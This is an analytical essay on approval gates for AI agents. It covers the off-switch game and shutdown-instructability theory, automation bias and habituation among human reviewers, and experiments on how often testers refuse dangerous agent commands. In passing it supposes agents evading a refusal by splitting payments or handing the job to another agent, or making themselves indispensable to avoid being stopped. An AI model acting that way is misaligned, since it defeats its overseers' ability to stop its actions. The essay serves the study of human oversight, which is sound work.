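| Constant approver | 980 | 20 | −1,020 | +780 |
| Careful reviewer | 970 | 4 | +570 | +930 |
| Coin-tosser | 490 | 10 | −510 | +390 |
| Surface reader | 882 | 18 | −918 | +702 |
| Blocking everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When harm costs 100, the careful reviewer leaves the company 1,590 better off than having no gate. The reviewer who tosses a coin halves the loss, but the company would do better still by switching the agent off.

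This holds for every insensitive reviewer. If she approves a share a of the acceptable requests and a share h of the harmful ones, the total is

980a − 2,000h.

If her answers are independent of the merits of the requests, a and h are the same on average. Call this common approval rate p. The total is then

p × (980 − 2,000) = p × (−1,020),

or p times the total without a gate. Since p lies between 0 and 1, the result always lies between blocking everything and approving everything, and can't beat the better of the two. It makes no difference whether she arrives at p by tossing a coin, judging tidiness or watching the clock. The result concerns averages, so a coin-tosser can still get lucky, but in this example she would end above zero only about once in a hundred batches of 1,000 requests.

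The difference-in-approval measure D, which is a − h, shows where the careful reviewer's advantage comes from. The total can also be written as

−1,020a + 2,000D.

For the careful reviewer, this is about −1,010 plus 1,580, or +570. An insensitive reviewer has a D of 0, so only the first term remains. She can improve it only by refusing more of everything.

When a harmful action costs 10, the total without a gate is +780. The best insensitive policy is now to approve everything, because each random refusal loses money on average. With 2 per cent of requests harmful, this holds as long as a harmful action costs less than 49 times what an acceptable one gains. But the company would get the same total without a gate and wouldn't have to pay a reviewer.

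Doctors make a similar comparison when they consider a screening test. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain a method that recommends a test if it brings the most benefit across a range of preferences. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* applies the method to screening for opioid misuse and requires a classifier to beat both treating every patient and treating none. Its formula for net benefit is

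(true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t),

where n is the number of patients and t is the probability of disease at which a doctor would be indifferent between treating and not treating.

When net benefit is calculated for a gate, refusing a request takes the place of treating a patient. If a harmful action loses the company 100 times what an acceptable one gains, the company is indifferent between approving and refusing when the odds of harm are 1 to 100, so t / (1 − t) is 0.01. The careful reviewer refuses 16 harmful requests and 10 acceptable ones, for a net benefit of 0.0159 per request, compared with 0.0102 for refusing everything and 0 for approving everything. She does better than both as long as the ratio of loss to gain is between about 0.6 and 242. Above that, the four harmful actions she approves outweigh the 970 acceptable ones, and the company should block everything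 until it finds a better reviewer.

Planners who assume that review works can go badly wrong, because a reviewer who approves everything would leave the quality of the agent's work unchanged in the cases reviewed. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a procedure for deciding whether a company's agents are reliable enough to deploy, assumes a success rate for human review. Raising that rate from 80 to 85 per cent increased the number of deployment policies that qualified from 318 to 472, out of 496, although the evidence about the agents was the same.

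### An obedient agent and a reviewer who isn't vigilant

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) sets out what a human and an AI system must each do for the human to benefit from being able to shut the system down. We can apply its definitions to the gate by treating a refusal as a request to shut down. The paper's request variable then becomes Y, the reviewer's answer, and its shutdown variable becomes A, which is 0 if the action doesn't happen. Let U be the value of the outcome to the human, U₀ the value it would have if the action were stopped, and I the information available to her. P is probability and E is expected value.

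- Obedience: P(A = 0 | do(Y = 0)) = 1. If she refuses, the action is certain not to happen.
- Vigilance: if E[U | I] < E[U₀ | I], then Y = 0. She refuses whenever her information makes going ahead worse, on average, than stopping.
- Caution: E[U₀] ≥ 0. Stopping does no harm on average.

Caution keeps an agent from avoiding refusals by making itself indispensable. Without it, an agent might shut down a company's old payroll system and then ask for permission to start the new one. If the reviewer refused, nobody would get paid, so even a vigilant reviewer might have to approve a poor system.

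Carey and Everitt call a system "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. They prove that such a system is beneficial, meaning that the human's expected utility, E[U], is at least 0. Let U₀ be her utility if the system stops. If going ahead would be worse than stopping, the vigilant human refuses and the obedient system stops, so she gets U₀. Otherwise, going ahead gives her at least U₀. Her expected utility is therefore at least the expected value of U₀, which caution ensures is not negative.

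If the gate works, obedience still holds with the constant approver, because do(Y = 0) overrides her habit of approving, as it did in the but-for test. Caution also holds, because a refused action is worth 0. But she is not vigilant. When harm costs 100, she should refuse a request she knows nothing about, because its expected value is −1.02, yet she approves it. The guarantee therefore no longer applies, and the company loses 1,020.

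The verdict changes if harm costs 10, because vigilance depends on what the reviewer can see. A request now has an expected value of +0.78, so a reviewer whose screen shows nothing about its merits is vigilant even if she approves it. She isn't vigilant if her screen shows the forged email and she approves anyway. The company still gains 780 in total, which is possible because Carey and Everitt's conditions are sufficient for benefit but not necessary.

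A reviewer who refuses everything is perfectly vigilant, since the definition allows unnecessary refusals. Vigilance resembles the refusal conditional without the approval conditional. A reviewer who approves everything is also vigilant if the agent never sends her a request she ought to refuse, but only because of the agent's behavior. Carey and Everitt define a related property, "shutdown alignment", for systems that stop when they need to, whatever the human tells them. Together with caution, this also guarantees benefit. But such a system may override a person who simply wants it to obey, so they think shutdown instructability protects human control better.

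The careful reviewer also fails Carey and Everitt's test if the screen showed her what was wrong with any of the four harmful requests she approved. They require vigilance with probability one because, for any lapse, one can imagine a harm severe enough to leave the human worse off than if she had shut the system down. For the careful reviewer, a harm greater than 242 would be severe enough. They acknowledge that the requirement is strict and leave open how close to it a system must come to be safe in practice. The condition identifies what the constant approver lacks, but it can't be used to rank her against a good reviewer who makes mistakes.

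### Why a thousand approvals don't test obedience

Carey and Everitt also define a weaker property, being "obedient on distribution":

P(A ≠ 0, Y = 0) = 0.

This requires only that the human never sees an action happen after she has refused it. If she approves every request, the requirement holds trivially, because she never refuses.

Suppose a programming error has disconnected the n key, so that the equation for the action is A = R instead of A = R and Y. The log will contain 1,000 requests, 1,000 approvals and 1,000 actions, just as it would if the key worked. The agent is obedient on distribution in both cases, but it is obedient in the full sense only if the key works, because with the key disconnected the payment would still go through under do(Y = 0).

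A reviewer who never refuses also leaves the agent's reaction to a refusal untested. The agent might split a refused payment into smaller ones or pass the job to another agent. Carey and Everitt count a system as shut down only if any agents it has created have also shut down, so rejecting one call may not be enough to stop the job.

The careful reviewer tests all this in her ordinary work, because she refuses about 26 requests in every 1,000. A company whose reviewer always approves has to arrange refusals on purpose, for instance by having a tester reject harmless requests and check whether the actions happen by another route. A few test refusals aren't enough. If the agent gets round one refusal in 20, there is more than a one-in-three chance that 20 test refusals will all hold.

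### What an agent gains by asking

So far the agent has had to ask for approval. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) says that software can require human review for certain actions, or the agent can request it when it is uncertain. When the choice is up to the agent, does it have any reason to consult a reviewer who always says yes?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses that choice with a game between a robot and a human. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action, and only she knows the action's value to her, Uₐ. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

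Let π(Uₐ) be the probability that she lets it go ahead with an action of value Uₐ. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(Uₐ)Uₐ] − max{E[Uₐ], 0},

the expected value of waiting minus that of its best alternative. A rational human allows the action if it is good for her and stops it if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is then never negative, and that it is positive if the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. Her answer is valuable because it gives the robot information it lacks.

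If the human always says yes, π is 1 for every action. The value of waiting is then E[Uₐ], the same as the value of acting at once, and the incentive reduces to

Δ = min{E[Uₐ], 0}.

This is never positive. The next table gives the expected values for an agent that knows only that 2 per cent of its requests are harmful.

| The agent's choice | If harm costs 100 | If harm costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −1.02 | +0.78 |
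| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a rational human | +0.98 | +0.98 |
| Wait for the careful reviewer | +0.57 | +0.93 |
| Wait for a constant approver | −1.02 | +0.78 |

With a penalty of 10 for harm, the agent does equally well whether it asks a reviewer who always approves or ignores her. It should drop the action if the penalty is 100, because asking her would then be as bad as going ahead without asking.

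Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach the general result about insensitive reviewers by imagining that chance replaces the human and lets the action proceed with a fixed probability p. The robot then never does better by waiting than by choosing the better of acting and switching off. They also work out the incentive when the robot's beliefs about Uₐ follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

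Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|P(C).

Here π′ is the rate at which the probability of permission rises with the value of the action, and C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. For any insensitive human, π′ is 0, so her corrections are pointless and can only lower Δ. A human who always approves makes no corrections if μ is positive. If μ is negative, she overrides the robot's correct decision to switch off every time, and Δ is −|μ|.

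*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, so it covers the running example, where the values aren't normally distributed. In the paper's analysis, the value of waiting depends on how often the human approves good actions and how often she approves bad ones. A reviewer who never refuses approves every action, good or bad, so waiting for her is worth exactly as much as acting without waiting.

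*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* points out that people need time and effort to evaluate proposals, so an agent that maximises expected value will weigh that time and effort against the information in the answer. A reviewer who always approves gives it no information. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes the case of an AI that asks and a human who simply trusts it, where asking changes the payoff only by the amount deducted for asking. Even if that amount is small, an agent that knew its reviewer always approved would stop consulting her if it could.

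An agent that overestimated the reviewer's judgment could do more damage. Suppose harm costs 100 and the agent believes that she is rational. It expects an average gain of 0.98 from each request, so it submits them all, she approves them, and the company loses an average of 1.02 each time. Without her, the agent would have dropped the requests and the company would have lost nothing. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* adds that the agent will also draw false conclusions about what people want, because it takes each mistaken approval as evidence that the action was good.

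### What the reviewer knows

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In one of their examples, an AI assistant has code to delete some files. The human knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

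| Operating system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a rational human should say yes only on version 2.0, and the average value is 1. Under the best policy, worth 1.75, the assistant runs the code for 1.0 without asking, because at worst it fails harmlessly, and asks about the code for 2.0, which might crash the computer.

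If the human always says yes, the assistant can average at most 0.5. She knows which version she has and could use that knowledge to prevent the crash, but it never affects her answer.

Garber and colleagues also prove that if the human's observations tell her nothing relevant beyond what the AI already knows, there is a best policy in which the AI never asks. So a perfectly rational reviewer may be of no use if she knows only what the agent shows her. The proof assumes the AI uses its information perfectly. A real agent may misread an email, and a reviewer who reads the same email can still catch the mistake.

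Developers could also make deference a goal in itself. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes separate goals for deferring to humans, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth and having little impact, all of which take priority over the agent's task. Such an agent would presumably keep asking a reviewer who always approves, even though it would learn nothing from her answers. The gate would stay in use, but the harmful actions would still go ahead.

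### The case for keeping the gate

A gate can delay an action long enough for someone else to stop it. If a payment waits overnight, the real supplier may call to ask about an email, or the bank may flag the account. When harm costs 100, other people would have to stop 11 of the 20 harmful actions for the company to benefit overall. But a reviewer who always approves may click within a second or two, and the delay helps only if someone else is watching. A timer that held every payment until morning would be more reliable. The delay must also come before any irreversible step. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* observes that a person who is asked after such a step has been notified but has no control.

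The gate also creates a record. In *Agent-Native Applications*, each review shows the reviewer the context and records her decision before the agent resumes. An accountant who later discovers the fraud can use the record to find other payments to the same account and perhaps recover some of the money. This works only if the record contains the details of each request and somebody looks at it. The software could log the same details without a reviewer, so her name adds information only if it reflects a judgment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of approvals for rubber-stamping and requiring reviewers to write down their reasons whether they agree or disagree.

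A reviewer who never refuses may still deter some bad requests, because people expect her to refuse them. Suppose an employee is thinking of using the agent to pay himself 4,200 euros, and expects to lose 8,400 euros' worth of salary and reputation if the reviewer catches him. If he cares only about the money, he will hold back when he thinks her chance of catching him is above one in three. He will no longer be deterred once a colleague tells him that she approves everything. A stranger who sends forged emails from abroad is unlikely to be deterred at all, since he loses almost nothing if a payment fails.

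An agent might learn to avoid requests that lead to refusals, but not from a reviewer who never refuses. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which extends the off-switch game to longer tasks, the AI's incentive to ask for oversight comes from the rewards it has learned to expect. If the reviewer always approved, the AI would get the same rewards whether it asked or acted without asking, apart from any penalty for asking.

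The best argument for the gate is that the company can put a better reviewer in it. Replacing the constant approver with the careful reviewer changes only the equation for Y, and when harm costs 100, it turns a loss of 1,020 into a gain of 570. A company without a gate would first have to build one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers give agents ways to pause and ask, with both human and AI-assisted oversight. The better reviewer could therefore be a person with more time or one who works with an AI checker.

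Replacing the reviewer with a careful one works only if a refusal stops the action and the prompt shows what the new reviewer needs to know. Somebody must also notice that the present reviewer isn't judging the requests. When harm costs 10, the careful reviewer gains the company only 150 more per 1,000 requests than constant approval does, so she is worth paying for only if reading a request costs less than 0.15.

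## Why do people approve without judging?

Few reviewers set out to approve everything, but one who starts by reading each request may end up approving almost anything. Psychologists have studied several processes that could cause this. She may accept the agent's recommendation instead of checking for herself, check less because the agent has been reliable, stop noticing prompts that all look alike, or miss dangers because they are rare. Lack of time and the trouble of refusing also make her more likely to approve. Most of the evidence comes from people who used cockpit displays, medical software or baggage images, so we should be careful in applying it to approval gates.

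### Accepting the recommendation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Suppose the agent's request for the 4,200-euro payment includes the note "matches invoice". A reviewer with automation bias treats the note as if it were her own check, so she approves the payment without opening the invoice and misses the wrong account number.

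Psychologists say people make a commission error when they follow wrong advice from an automated aid. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it. For example, a reviewer might approve a forged payment because a fraud scanner showed no warning.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both errors in an experiment published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on this research, describes how 80 students flew eight short simulated flights on a computer. Each student kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marked point. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map never were. Of the 100 events, the aid failed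 to announce 6 and gave a wrong instruction at 6 others.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events (41 per cent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 per cent). Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions (65 per cent), although the correct information was on the same screen. On the 88 events where the aid was right, they responded correctly 94 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for students without it. Over all 100 events, they did slightly better than students without the aid.

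If following an instruction counts as approving it, these students approved 94 per cent of the good instructions and 65 per cent of the bad ones. Their D, the difference between the two approval rates, was about 0.29, compared with 0.79 for the careful reviewer.

The students might have looked at the gauges and trusted the aid more, or they might not have looked. To find out, Skitka asked 70 other students to imagine that they were pilots. The plane's computer indicated that the first engine was on fire, while the gauges indicated that the second was failing. Each student decided 18 times which engine to shut down, and each time the experimenters said how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On average the students favoured neither source, and when one was more reliable, most of them followed it. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check other information,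 rather than because they see it and discount it. Carla, the accountant who clicked without reading, made the same kind of mistake. But the students in this experiment had both readings in front of them and nothing else to do, so it can't rule out that busier people discount what they see.

### Checking a reliable system less

Complacency means checking a system less when it has been reliable. After a hundred good requests in a row, a reviewer turns to her email and only glances at each new request before approving it, so she misses the first bad one.

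*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, looks at the first time an aid fails after working correctly, and associates wrong advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey's review of earlier experiments, found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Researchers had usually treated complacency and automation bias as independent, but the review proposed a single model, based on attention, to explain both. On this account, a programmer who approves a coding agent's commands while writing her own code is at more risk than someone who only reviews.

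People can rely too much on a system even when they underestimate its accuracy. The students in Skitka's study estimated that the aid's instructions were right about 82 per cent of the time, but they were actually right 94 per cent of the time. Students who thought the aid was wrong more often followed fewer of its wrong instructions (a correlation of −0.44). Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions, and this correlation was stronger (0.66).

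Self-confidence matters too. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, cites a 1992 finding by Lee and Moray that people tend to follow a system when they trust it more than their own judgment. A reviewer who knows little about shell commands may therefore defer to a coding agent even if she has seen it make mistakes.

### The same prompt again

Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps repeating. A reviewer who sees the same approval box all day may approve before taking in the text, and miss the one line that is different. This can happen even if she distrusts the agent, because habituation comes from the repeated prompt rather than from the agent's good record.

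Vance and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed 102 students for three working weeks. Each day the students picked three of ten apps from an online store, installed them on their own Android phones and ranked them. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers told the students not to install any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these four permissions before they started. They didn't know that the researchers ran the store and had checked that the apps were safe.

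The students saw about five warnings a day, about a third of which listed a forbidden permission. At the start, students refused 87 per cent of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same refused only 55 per cent. A second group, whose warnings kept changing in appearance and were sometimes animated, still refused 76 per cent.

The students still knew which permissions were dangerous. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7, and about the harmless ones at 2.0. Some of the decline may be due to learning, since a student who had installed a forbidden app and come to no harm had a reason to worry less. But students refused more often after a break of a day or more, though the increase was only just statistically significant. That fits habituation better, because a day off gives no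 new evidence about the apps. The reviewer in the earlier example, with 600 requests in a shift, sees more than 100 times as many prompts a day as these students did.

### Dangers that rarely appear

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. A reviewer who has seen hundreds of harmless requests may read the next one attentively and still stop looking for problems too soon.

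*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports an artificial baggage-screening task in which searchers missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. In the running example, 2 per cent of requests are harmful, which is between one in ten and one in a hundred. A reviewer who missed 16 to 30 per cent of the 20 harmful requests would approve 3 to 6 of them. The careful reviewer, who approves 4, may therefore be doing about as well as a conscientious person can.

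According to CREST's *detecting rare targets*, a guide based on visual search research, people search less persistently before deciding that a rare target is absent, and they often look straight at it without identifying it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* adds that some searchers get so used to answering "absent" that they respond too quickly. If a reviewer approves a payment this way, a few seconds to take back her answer might be enough for her to correct it.

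Reviewers may miss some kinds of harmful request because each kind is rarer than harmful requests overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game called Airport Scanner, in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item in luggage. They spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. If 2 per cent of an agent's requests are harmful but only 1 in 1,000 involves a forged invoice, a reviewer could catch most of the harmful requests and still miss most of the forged invoices.

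An agent's errors also become harder to catch as it becomes more reliable. In the earlier example, only 2 of the responsive agent's 982 requests were harmful, or about 0.2 per cent. If the careful reviewer caught 80 per cent of these, as assumed there, an average of 0.4 harmful actions would go ahead. If the reviewer caught only 27 per cent, as the players did with slightly rarer items, the average would be 1.5.

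*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies that found the effect even in trained radiologists and airport security staff. But a forged invoice may look exactly like a real one, so reading a payment request is different from searching a picture for something with a recognisable shape, such as a knife.

### Little time and a cost to refusing

Refusing often takes more work than approving. A reviewer who refuses a request may have to explain what is wrong and then read the agent's next attempt, whereas approving it clears it from her queue. So she may approve a request even when she notices that something looks odd.

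The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data using suggestions labelled as AI-generated. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, also cites evidence that people are more likely to defer to an AI system when its output is harder to verify independently.

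The evidence on time pressure is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that earlier studies disagree about whether it increases automation bias, and suggests the effect may depend on the task. A mild deadline may make little difference, but a reviewer who has too little time to read a request can't judge it properly, even if she has no automation bias.

### Deliberately wrong advice from AI

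Researchers have since run similar experiments with AI advice, often with deliberate errors mixed in. Dratsch and colleagues did this with radiologists in 2023, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats their study as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale after seeing a suggested rating for each, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

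The table shows how often the radiologists gave the right rating. The last column gives the lowest D consistent with these figures, if adopting the suggested rating counts as approving it.

| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Lowest possible D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | About 0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.06 |
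| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.28 |

Inexperienced radiologists adopted about 80 per cent of the correct suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, they gave a wrong rating about 80 per cent of the time. If they copied all those wrong ratings from the suggestions, they accepted good and bad advice equally often. Some of the wrong ratings may have been their own mistakes, so their true D was probably higher. Even so, these trained doctors may have come close to insensitive approval while looking at the evidence themselves.

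The comparison is between cases with right suggestions and cases with wrong ones, so part of the gap comes from good advice helping the radiologists, and the figures don't show how they would have done without advice. The suggestions also came from a simulated system, whose error rate of 12 in 40 is much higher than the 20 in 1,000 of the running example. The rare-target experiments suggest that radiologists would be less alert to rarer errors, but a system with fewer errors would also do less harm.

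*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another simulated study, which did compare advice with no advice. Correct AI support made the 223 healthcare professionals much more likely to reach the right decision, while wrong recommendations made them much less accurate than they were unaided. Language models seem to have a similar effect. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised controlled trial in which physicians who used a state-of-the-art model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong.

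### Distrust and studies that found little bias

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people were significantly more likely to reject correct advice from an AI system than to accept incorrect advice. This was true both of people from the United States Military Academy at West Point and of members of the general public. Participants made an identification, saw the system's recommendation and could then change their answer. The study counted automation bias when someone switched from their own answer to a wrong recommendation, which happened at a rate of 9.0 per cent in one group and 3.9 per cent in the other. It tested only for commission errors, so it doesn't show how often people would miss a problem that the system failed to mention.

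*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians also gained little from good advice. The 50 physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. One group could use a language model as well as the usual resources, and the other had only the usual resources. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. The physicians may have rejected the model's good suggestions or failed to ask for them, and the scores don't show which. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomised trial that found a modest improvement with GPT-4 when physicians received patient information in stages.

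*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for automation bias in real clinics. In this randomised trial, some patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. A classifier did little better than chance at telling from the physicians' notes which patients had used it. The researchers also found no significant differences between the groups in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This is evidence that the physicians were not simply copying the chatbot's assessments. But the researchers compared the notes as a whole, so the results don't show what a physician would do with a wrong assessment.

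Incentives may explain some of the disagreement between studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in a task such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend and earned more by working fast. All four studies without automation bias used experts on tasks that suited their work, and other studies of this kind found only weak evidence of it. The survey suggests that much of the bias may come from people who have no incentive to check. Dratsch's radiologists are an exception, since they showed automation bias even though they were experts doing a familiar task. An employee whose manager counts the requests she clears per hour has much the same incentives as an online worker.

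### What has been tried

Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students in the flight simulator. Some worked alone and some in pairs, and half saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. Each student also received one of three kinds of training. The first group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and the second group learned that they must. The third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them.

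Only the training reduced commission errors. Students who had learned about the errors still followed an average of 2.59 of the 6 wrong instructions (43 per cent), compared with 3.31 for those told that they must check and 3.84 for those told that they could. None of the remedies reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid gave no warning. Adding a second person didn't reduce either kind of error, which is another reason to doubt that two signatures are much safer than one.

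*Trusting the Tool* (2026), which applies this research to language models that look for security flaws in code, cites evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance. Explanations reduce over-reliance when they make verifying the AI's output easy compared with doing the task alone. For the forged payment, a paragraph on why the agent trusts the supplier might make the reviewer more confident without helping her to check. Showing the account number on the request beside the one from the supplier's last paid invoice would let her see the problem at once.

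People also rely less on AI advice if they have to decide before they see it, according to research that *Trusting the Tool* cites. This is hard to arrange at an approval gate, because the request reveals what the agent wants to do. A developer could still do it for one detail by asking the reviewer to look up the supplier's account number and type it in before the agent's version appears. The reviewer would catch the forgery if she looked in the company's records, but not if she copied the number from the forged email. The step would also take time, so it would suit a few risky requests better than a whole queue. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, all participants answered before they saw the advice, which may have contributed to the low rates of automation bias.

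Accountability may also affect whether people judge what they approve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface. But making someone answer for her approvals can't help if she has no time to read the requests or can't find out what is wrong with them. Accountability might even encourage her to refuse good requests to protect herself.

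Rare targets have proved especially difficult. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in later work, including having people search in pairs and making them respond more slowly. The only one that worked gave searchers occasional bursts of frequent targets and told them after each answer whether they were right. They then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms, as we would expect if the bursts had made them more willing to say a target was present.

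*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that spreading known targets through a search task, and telling searchers afterwards whether they had been right, reduced misses. The benefit depended on how often the same kind of target appeared among the probes. Planting forged invoices in a reviewer's queue may therefore help her spot forged invoices but not dangerous shell commands. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over double screening.

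Changing the question may work better. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports three experiments with about 40 adults each. Participants picked the item most similar to the target every time, even when no target was there, and missed far fewer rare targets as a result. A gate could similarly require the reviewer to mark the most suspicious detail in each request before she answers. She would then have to look at every request, but these experiments don't show whether the method works for text or whether she would soon mark details by habit too.

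### From accepting advice to approving actions

In most of these experiments, people were less sensitive than they should have been, but in few were they completely insensitive. After three weeks of identical warnings, students still refused more than half of the forbidden apps. Wolfe's searchers still found 70 per cent of the rarest targets. But some individuals can behave much like constant approvers even when the average person does not. In Skitka's first experiment, 23 per cent of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions. If every student had followed wrong instructions at the average rate of 65 per cent, independently each time, only about 8 per cent would have followed all six.

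Accepting advice is also a different task from approving an action. A radiologist who sees a suggested rating has the mammogram in front of her and would have to rate it anyway. A reviewer who approves an agent's action usually hasn't done the agent's work and may have to reconstruct it to find an error, which makes deferring more tempting. But she is asked directly whether the action should happen, and the risk of losing 4,200 euros may make her more careful than a student in a simulator.

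The study of app warnings by Vance and colleagues comes closest to an approval gate, because the app was installed only if the student said yes. But the students had already learned four reasons to refuse, and the warning stated in plain words which one applied. An agent's reviewer often hasn't learned the reasons to refuse in advance and doesn't get a warning that states them.

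## How often do people stop harmful actions by AI agents?

In three experiments published in 2026, people refused between 14 and 76 per cent of harmful requests from AI agents. The rate was lowest when people were busy with coding work and saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is the situation most like everyday use of a coding agent.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest of these experiments. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the experiment was about their approvals. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no damage, because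 only the displayed text had changed.

The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6 per cent. They refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also gave the same commands to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block an action. It blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent, and its rate did not fall in longer sessions.

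Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other two figures in the table can be calculated from the totals.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the 937 the classifier blocked alone. Testers refused 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it missed. The commands it missed were apparently harder for people to spot too.

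Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 13.6 per cent refusal rate is an average across testers. Perhaps every tester had about a one-in-seven chance of refusing, or perhaps about one in seven read everything and the rest approved whatever they were shown. The experimenters would have had to show each tester several dangerous commands to find out which.

Anthropic published these results in an article arguing for the classifier as a replacement for permission prompts, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and a developer whose own files are at risk may read more carefully. But the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them. Because the sample is large, chance accounts for only about 2 percentage points either way. The decline within sessions is less certain,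 because Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. Testers who got through 50 prompts before seeing it may have been clicking quickly from the start.

### Comparing 86 per cent with 97 per cent

In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93 per cent. Anthropic takes such a high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. But the careful reviewer in the thousand-request example also approves about 97 per cent of her requests, because almost all of them are acceptable. Her detection rate, 80 per cent, differs from that of Anthropic's testers.

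We can estimate D, the difference between the two approval rates, by using 97 per cent as the rate for acceptable requests. The testers approved 86.4 per cent of the dangerous commands, so D is about 0.11, compared with 0.79 for the careful reviewer. For testers who had already seen 50 prompts, D is about 0.02, which means they refused dangerous commands only slightly more often than users refuse ordinary ones.

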